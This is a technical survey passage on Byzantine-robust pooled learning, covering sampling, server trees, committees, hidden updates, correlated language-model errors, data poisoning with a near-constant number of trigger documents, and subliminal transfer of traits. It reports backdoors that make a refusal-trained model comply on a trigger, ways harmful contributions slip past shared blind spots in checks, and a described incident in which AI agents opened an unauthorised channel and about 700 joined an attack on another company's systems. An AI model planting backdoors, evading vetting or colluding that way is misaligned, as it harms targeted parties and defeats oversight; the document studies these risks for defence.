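| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

When faults are rare, a tiny sample is safe from takeover, but reaching the best order of error requires sampling thousands of contributors because the achievable error is so small. With 20 percent faulty, a pool of 1,000 can reach the best order of error by sampling less than a fifth of its members. Sampling also makes slow aggregation rules practical. For example, Krum compares 67,896 pairs in a sample of 369, whatever the size of the pool.

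### Experiments with sampling

Allouah and colleagues tested sampling on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. The pool had 150 contributors, 30 of them Byzantine, and training ran for 500 rounds with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. They tried samples of 1 to 56 contributors. Training failed with samples of fewer than 30. The formula recommends 57 for a pool that is 20 percent Byzantine, about twice that number.

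This result depends partly on the assumption that Byzantine contributors take over the model completely whenever a sample contains more of them than the rule can tolerate. In those cases, the researchers set every model parameter to zero. The experiment therefore shows how often bad samples occur and whether training recovers from the worst outcome, but it does not measure how much damage a particular attack would do.

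In a second set of tests, 15 of the 150 contributors were Byzantine and used four types of attack. Following their formula, the researchers sampled 26 contributors per round on FEMNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where training took 1,500 rounds. Accuracy against the stronger attacks improved when each contributor took 35 training steps before reporting instead of 5. This agrees with their theory, because averaging over more steps reduces the noise in which attackers can hide. A pool of 150 is too small to test the second threshold.

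### What sampling leaves out

In a pool of a million, a server that samples 369 contributors per round reaches each of them about once every 2,700 rounds. In a run of 500 rounds, it would never receive an update from about 83 percent of them. This does little harm if everyone is estimating the same gradient. But if only one contributor has learned a particular lesson, there is an 83 percent chance that the server never receives it, whether or not a robust rule would have discarded it. To include everyone once, the server has to receive n updates of d numbers each, so the work grows at least in proportion to n, whichever rule the server uses.

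Sampling also interferes with momentum, which removes the noise floor by averaging each contributor's gradients over many rounds. A contributor that reports once in 2,700 rounds has no recent gradients to average. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a server that samples contributors can remove this floor.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, consider the sample sizes in the 2024 paper too large for efficient communication. In their method, the server stores the latest momentum from every contributor. Each round, it requests new values from a small sample and applies the robust rule to both the new and stored values. The rule therefore always covers the whole pool, in which Byzantine contributors are a minority. On CIFAR-10, with 20 percent of contributors Byzantine and 10 percent sampled per round, training with this method remained stable while existing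 methods diverged.

This saves communication but not the server's work, because the server still has to store n updates and aggregate all of them every round. The stored updates also go out of date. With 10 percent of contributors sampled each round, they are about nine rounds old on average, and in a pool of a million with 369 sampled, they would be thousands of rounds old. The convergence proof also requires a step size that shrinks in proportion to the sampling rate.

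Random sampling also relies on honest and Byzantine contributors being equally available. Maric and Abbas show how attackers can exploit a difference in availability. If 10 percent of a pool is Byzantine and always online, while honest phones are available only a tenth of the time, Byzantine contributors make up 53 percent of those available. A larger sample would only make a Byzantine majority in the sample more likely. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the influence of contributors that take part unusually often, and postponing a round when too few are available. Both remedies slow the pool down, and the first also penalises honest machines with good connections.

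### Trees of servers

Arranging servers in a tree lets every contributor submit an update without the central server having to process them all. In a pool of a million contributors, 10,000 local servers could each combine 100 updates, 100 regional servers could each combine 100 local results, and a central server could combine the 100 regional results. With Krum, each of these 10,101 servers compares 4,950 pairs, for a total of about 50 million comparisons instead of the 500 billion a single server would make.

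Aggregating in a tree doesn't change the mean, because the average of the averages of equal-sized groups is the overall average. Most robust rules give a different result in a tree. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) gives an example with six updates, where Multi-Krum selects one set when it is applied to all six together and a different set when it is applied first to five and then to the survivors and the sixth.

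A tree can also let a faulty minority take control. Attackers who make up half of a local group may control its result. If they control half the groups in a region, they may control the region, and with half the regions they may control the model. Well-placed attackers therefore need only half of half of half of the pool, or 12.5 percent. Deeper trees are more fragile. In a ten-level tree where every server takes the median of three inputs, 1,024 well-placed attackers can outvote the other 58,025 contributors.

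Assigning contributors to groups at random prevents this concentration. If 10 percent of the pool is Byzantine and the groups have ten members, only about 0.16 percent of groups will be at least half Byzantine. The servers at the next level then receive few faulty results and can easily outvote them. However, real trees tend to follow geography or network layout, and an attacker may control most of the machines in one place.

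The servers in the tree can be faulty too. A single faulty regional server can replace the combined result of 10,000 contributors, even if all of them are honest.

Centered clipping suits a tree of servers better than Krum does. If all local servers use the same starting guess v and radius τ, each can add up its contributors' clipped differences from v and send the sum to the central server, which then gets the same result it would have computed from all the individual updates. The central server can also reject any sum for 100 contributors that is longer than 100τ, so a faulty local server with 100 contributors can do no more harm than 100 Byzantine contributors.

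### Agreement without a trusted server

Without a trusted server, the contributors have to agree on the result among themselves. A Byzantine contributor can send different updates to different peers. Honest contributors can discover this only by comparing what they received, which takes extra messages.

The number of messages needed for agreement can grow with the square of the number of contributors. Dolev and Reischuk proved in 1985 that any deterministic protocol for agreement despite f Byzantine participants needs on the order of f² messages in the worst case. With far fewer, some participant would receive messages from so few others that attackers could control all of those senders and keep the participant uninformed. The proof gives a minimum of about f²/4. If a tenth of the pool is Byzantine, this comes to 25 messages for 100 contributors, 250,000 for 10,000, and 2.5 billion for a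 million, which is 2,500 per contributor in the largest pool.

These messages can be much shorter than an update, because contributors can compare hashes. But in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, the extra data for each contributor grow with the square of the number of contributors. For a model with a billion parameters, these data are as large as the update itself at about 32,000 contributors and a thousand times as large at a million.

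Gillespie reduces the need for agreement. A robust rule doesn't depend on the order in which updates arrive, so contributors only have to end up with the same set of updates and exclude the same cheaters. Each contributor signs its updates. If it sends two versions of the same update, the signatures prove it, and everyone who sees the proof excludes that contributor without a vote. Each contributor then applies the rule itself. This has to be done in exact integer arithmetic, because a tiny rounding difference could make Multi-Krum select a different update. In a prototype with ten machines, three of them Byzantine, all the honest machines produced identical results. But each machine receives every update and repeats the entire aggregation, so with Multi-Krum the pool's total work grows as n³d. The guarantee also covers only a single round, so contributors still have to agree on which result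 to build on before starting the next.

Randomised committees avoid the quadratic bound by accepting a tiny chance of failure. The contributors jointly generate a random number that determines a small committee, which then acts for everyone. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) draws the committee using existing methods in which each contributor's communication grows only as a power of log n. These methods require that less than a quarter of the pool is Byzantine and that attackers cannot take over committee members after the draw.

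A committee can be small only if the faulty share of the pool is well below the share the committee can tolerate. If a committee needs fewer than a quarter of its members to be faulty, and the chance that it fails this condition must be at most one in a trillion, the same type of bound as for sampling gives a size of about 300 members when 10 percent of the pool is Byzantine and about 3,800 when 20 percent is.

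### Keeping updates hidden

An update can reveal private information about the data behind it. For example, attackers can sometimes reconstruct a training image from a gradient. Privacy systems therefore hide individual updates from the server, but most robust aggregation rules have to compare those updates.

One solution is to split every number into random-looking shares, such as 7 into 12 and −5, and give each share to a different machine. The machines can add hidden numbers by adding their own shares, without exchanging any messages. Finding out which of two hidden numbers is larger takes many messages, so computing medians and distances does too.

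Hiding the updates can also change how fast the work grows with the number of contributors, n. Sorting n visible values takes about n log n comparisons, but in *PRoVeFL* (2026), a system for hidden updates, the trimmed mean compares every pair of updates, as Krum does, so the work for both rules grows with the square of n. The work for FLTrust and for a simple limit on update length remains linear, because they check each update against one reference or one limit. With the length limit, two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters, communication came to 5 megabytes regardless of the number of contributors.

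*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes another linear method, which weights contributors by their reputation. Aggregation took 0.8 seconds for 10 contributors and 14.2 seconds for 200, and the server's memory use rose from 340 megabytes to 2.8 gigabytes. The paper suggests a tree of servers for pools of more than 100 contributors.

A less demanding compromise is to hide updates only within groups. The server receives the average of each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Larger groups give more privacy but, as with bucketing, raise the share of spoiled averages. If 10 percent of the pool is Byzantine, about 41 percent of random groups of five contain at least one Byzantine member, which a robust rule can still tolerate. For groups of ten, the figure is 65 percent, which is more than any robust rule can tolerate.

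Even the combined result can reveal something about an individual, so many systems add random noise. If every contributor adds noise to its own update, the honest updates vary more, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. Adding noise only to the combined result avoids this, but without a trusted server the contributors have to generate the noise jointly.

### Giskard: a tree of committees

Giskard, the system that Touat and colleagues published in June 2026, combines trees, committees, hidden updates and shared noise. It turns the median into a series of counts:

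1. Everyone learns a trial value for each parameter, halfway along the range in which the median must lie.
2. Each contributor compares its own number with the trial value. It sends 1 if its number is no larger and 0 otherwise, split into shares for a local committee.
3. The committee checks that every hidden answer is 0 or 1, adds up the answers, and passes shares of the total to the committee above it.
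4. The top committee adds noise and reveals the total count. If more than half the contributors answered 1, the median lies in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.
5. The process repeats with the remaining half.

In the pool of five, the first parameter's values are −50, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the range runs from −2 to 2, the first trial value is 0. Only E answers 1, so the median lies above 0. The next trial value is 1, and four contributors answer 1, so the median is between 0 and 1. After ten rounds, the range is 0.004 wide and its upper end is the correct median, 1.0. E's −50 counts as a single 1 each time, however extreme it is. Adding the counts through the tree does not change the result, because counts add up exactly.

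For each count, the busiest contributor's communication grows as d·log³n, where n is the number of contributors and d is the dimension of each contribution. It grows as dn·log²n if a single committee serves the whole pool, and as dn² if everyone communicates with everyone. Touat and colleagues calculated that, with 10 percent of contributors faulty, the busiest contributor would have to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a pool of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a pool of a million. This is a fivefold increase, compared with a 572-fold increase for a single committee. Total communication is somewhat higher than with a single committee.

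However, these figures are for the median of a single number. Transferring 1.99 terabytes at a billion bits per second takes more than four hours, and in theory the traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The system therefore solves the problem of growth in the number of contributors but still requires far too much traffic for a large model. About 90 percent of the traffic comes from generating the noise in the top committee, so a pool that did not need this protection could avoid most of it. Traffic also depends heavily on the faulty share, and in a pool of a million it falls to 146 gigabytes with 5 percent faulty and rises to 3.09 petabytes with 20 percent. Touat and colleagues derived these numbers from a working implementation of the components, not from a run with a million machines.

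A separate simulation, run without encryption, tested the rule's accuracy. It had 11,850 contributors, 24 percent of them Byzantine, and a weak privacy requirement. Under the strongest attack, a model for recognising handwritten characters reached 63.1 percent accuracy. When contributors added noise to their own updates instead, accuracy was 16.0 percent with the better of two robust rules.

Without noise, Giskard's median was a weakness when contributors held very different data. In a pool of 100 with 25 Byzantine members, it reached 18 percent accuracy on handwritten digits under the same type of attack, compared with 47 percent for the trimmed mean. A spectral rule reached 97 percent, but it relies on repeated matrix calculations that Touat and colleagues consider too demanding to perform on hidden updates.

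## Faults shared by copies and harm from a few bad contributions

Most guarantees for pooled learning assume that faulty contributors are a minority and that the harm they can do is roughly proportional to their share of the pool. Copies of one AI system can violate the first assumption because they share parameters and therefore weaknesses. Experiments with poisoned training data cast doubt on the second assumption.

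### Independent faults and common causes

If each contributor has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that at least half are faulty falls exponentially as the number of contributors grows. Now suppose the contributors are copies of one model, and there is also a 0.1 percent chance that a flaw in their shared parameters makes them all fail at once. Adding more copies does not reduce that chance.

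| Pool size | Chance of a faulty half, independent faults only | With the shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 26 | 0.00003% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻²²% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

The average share of faulty contributors, α, does not measure the risk of shared faults. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being faulty, a pool of 10,000 nearly always contains about 100 faulty copies. If there is instead a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw affects every copy, α is still 1 percent, but the pool contains either no faulty copies or 10,000. Error bounds for a pool with 1 percent faulty copies apply only to the independent case.

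An aggregation rule cannot correct a fault that all contributors share. Suppose a flaw adds (3, −2) to every update in the pool of five. The coordinate-wise median moves from (1.0, 1.0) to (4.0, −1.0), which reverses the step for the second parameter. The mean of A, B, C and D moves to the same point, so the rule's error as measured by κ is still zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* that a shared error passes unchanged through the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and any other rule whose output shifts with its inputs. Recomputing the updates does not catch the error either, because a validator that runs the same flawed model gets the same wrong result and approves the update.

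### Effective votes

Most real cases lie between full independence and total failure. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two contributors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If each error has variance σ², the mean of n errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. A smaller pool of independent contributors would achieve the same variance, and its size is the number of effective votes:

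n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the pool.

| Correlation ρ | 10 contributors | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, which might look negligible, a million copies are worth fewer than ten independent contributors.

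The formula describes the precision of an average and can be a poor guide to rare disasters. In the example with a 0.1 percent chance of total failure, the correlation between two copies is only 0.009, so the formula gives up to 112 effective votes. A pool of 112 independent contributors would practically never have a faulty majority, but these copies all fail together one time in a thousand.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that such a floor exists only when a committee can meet circumstances in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. In a very large committee, the chance of a wrong majority equals the chance of meeting those circumstances. If they never occur, correlation slows the committee's progress towards the right answer but does not stop it.

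### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice benchmark, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Errors may therefore become more alike as models improve.

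Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the correlation between copies' errors directly, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent, while averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. The random part of each answer varied independently, but it was small compared with the error the model made every time it answered that question.

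Other tests compared different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies.

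| Test | Correlation | Votes | Effective votes | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Different models, Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Sentence pairs, Kohli | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Product data, *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

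Some of this correlation arises because hard questions mislead people as well as models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But Kohli estimated that question difficulty explained at most about a third of the accuracy the nine models lost because their errors were correlated.

These tests measured wrong answers, but copies can also misbehave together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI found a way to communicate without permission. About 1,200 agents used the channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company's systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that one unreleased model was the main participant and a second model accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.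 Most of the agents involved were therefore probably copies of a single model.

The 700 were more than half of the 1,200 agents on the channel but a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They had also read one another's messages, so the incident does not show how many would have done the same alone. Still, if the 1,200 had been a learning pool and the 700 had sent harmful updates, the share of harmful contributors would have exceeded the breakdown point of every aggregation rule.

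### Remedies for shared faults

Using different models lowers the correlation, though not by much. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which raises the maximum number of effective votes from 1.9 to 2.9. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model. Buying models from several companies doesn't guarantee diversity. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in a simulated financial market, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak ones from the same company. An operator therefore has to measure how similarly the models behave.

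Even developing programs separately does not make their failures independent. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently for the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A recent replication with 48 programs, written by coding agents using 23 different models, also found substantial shared failures.

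Diversity also limits what a pool can share. Different models can exchange data and written lessons but cannot simply average their updates, because averaging requires models with the same structure and a common starting point.

Staggered updates limit the damage from flaws introduced by a new version. If an operator first installs the version on 10 percent of the copies, a flaw in it affects at most a tenth of the pool. A robust rule can tolerate that many faults, and the copies without the update provide a comparison. Staggering does not help against a flaw that every version inherited from the original training, or one that stays dormant until all copies have the new version. It also delays the benefits of pooling, because most copies have to wait for what the others have learned. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends version control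 and independent review for everything the copies share, including prompts, tools and the model itself.

Outside checks can do more, provided they bring new evidence. Aksu's main result is that when a check accepts an answer, it multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by a fixed ratio, the rate at which the check accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 55 percent of the time and each check accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Answers that pass one check are correct 83 percent of the time, and answers that pass five independent checks are correct 99.9 percent of the time. But checks that examine the same evidence cannot do better together than the best possible use of that evidence.

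Proof checkers, measured results and trusted data can expose a shared fault by supplying new evidence. People also err more independently than models do. In Kohli's study, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. Fortuna and Bertalanič used trusted data, in the form of questions with known answers, to recalibrate the models, but this removed only each model's overall bias and not its errors on particular questions.

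### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Harm is not always proportional to the faulty share of a pool. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a kind of harm that a fixed number of bad contributions can still cause as the pool grows.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. In each dataset they hid 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model,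 although the poisoned share was about 20 times smaller.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests. The model learned from hidden examples to comply when a request included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of these examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

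Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The clean data probably also do little to weaken the backdoor, because they never contain the trigger and so do not teach the model how to respond to it. For the same reason, a backdoor can work perfectly while barely changing the average loss, the quantity that most guarantees for robust training limit.

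The experiments covered only simple behaviours that depend on a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The experiments did not test whether the backdoors survive safety training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened one of them. The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold for harm.

### How many checks a growing pool needs

Nobody has shown that the result carries over to the lessons AI agents might pool, but the consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose that n contributions arrive, a share α of them are harmful, and the pool can tolerate T harmful ones. Each check misses a harmful contribution with probability q, and a contribution enters the pool only if it passes k independent checks. The expected number of harmful contributions that get through is αn·qᵏ, so the pool needs

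k ≥ ln(αn/T) / ln(1/q)

The table is for α = 1 percent, q = 0.1 and T = 250.

| Contributions | Harmful | Checks per contribution | Harmful ones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 5 | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in the pool adds one check per contribution. When the pool grows a thousandfold, from a million to a billion contributions, the total number of checks grows 2,500-fold.

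The number of checks needed changes little with the tolerance. A pool that could tolerate at most one harmful contribution would need four checks on each of a million contributions, or seven on each of a billion. This stricter limit may be realistic for written lessons, which other agents can act on without training.

More checks also discard more good contributions. If each check wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, independently of the others, two checks together reject about 10 percent and five reject about 23 percent. Unusual lessons would probably be rejected most often, since they are the hardest to judge.

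### Checks with a common blind spot

The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose each check still misses 10 percent of harmful contributions, but 1 percent of harmful contributions exploit a weakness shared by all the checks and so always pass. At a million contributions, two checks let through about 180 harmful ones, still below 250. At a billion, 100,000 get through no matter how many checks the pool adds.

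In this example, the correlation between the errors of two checks is only 0.09, far below the correlations measured between language models. If fewer than 250 harmful contributions are to pass the checks in a pool of a billion contributions, the blind spot can cover at most 0.0025 percent of the harmful ones, and this limit shrinks in proportion as the pool grows. A large pool that uses copies of one model to vet the contributions of other copies is therefore likely to reach a point where extra checks no longer help. An attacker who finds the blind spot can send only contributions that exploit it.

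Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reported a more optimistic result in *PerMIT*. In their system, users and agents confirm an item from shared memory before using it, and an item with enough confirmations becomes available to everyone without further checks. They proved that the risk of accepting a poisoned item can fall as the community grows, even if each user does no more checking, because each check benefits everybody. In a test with up to 90 agents, none of the direct attacks they tried succeeded.

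The proof's stated assumptions include limits on the checkers' error rates and on the number of identities an attacker controls. If the checkers were all copies of one model, a poisoned item that deceived one of them would probably deceive most of the others, and many confirmations would be little better evidence than one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* that copying a claim also makes it look better supported than it is.

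### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Checks can also fail because a contribution contains nothing that a reader would recognise as harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that have no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in this way:

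1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent under the best settings with the model's standard prompt. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful tendencies through other kinds of data. Their explanation is that a student with the same starting parameters as the teacher moves towards the teacher when trained to imitate any of its output, even output unrelated to the trait.

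Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. When Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, the effect depended on the size of the add-on. It vanished when they trained all the parameters, and mostly disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. But Tang, Anand and Paulo found it in a small model even when they trained all the parameters (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new fine-tuning tasks, although some traits did not pass through some tasks.

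It is also unclear how much the effect depends on a common starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data and designs, but it was much weaker. In runs where the student's preference exceeded that of every control, the typical increase was 35 percentage points between identical models and less than 1 point between models that differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data.

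Copies of one system are therefore the most exposed. Their common starting point makes their updates easy to average, but it also makes it easier for one copy to pass on a trait to the others.

### The limits of vetting by content

Someone who searched the number lists for references to animals would find none, and the trait is no easier to spot in ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher only paraphrased existing text, and the researchers removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. A preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference.

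The signal may not be present in any single contribution. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number appeared in the teacher's output, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists retained between 40 and 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. An inspector who examined the lists one at a time would see only ordinary numbers, because the pattern is visible only across thousands of them.

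Adding inspectors is a poor solution. A pool of a million needs two independent checks per contribution if each check misses 10 percent of such contributions, but 368 if each misses 99 percent. Tests on trusted data can also miss the trait, because a student can acquire it and still perform its task well.

Vetting can instead examine where a contribution came from. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits. One thorough test would cover a pool of identical copies, but copies that learn from separate work gradually diverge, so the operator would have to retest each one as it changes. The tester also has to guess which traits to look for. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* searches for hidden traits without knowing them in advance, and in the paper's experiments it prevented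 their transfer without harming task performance.
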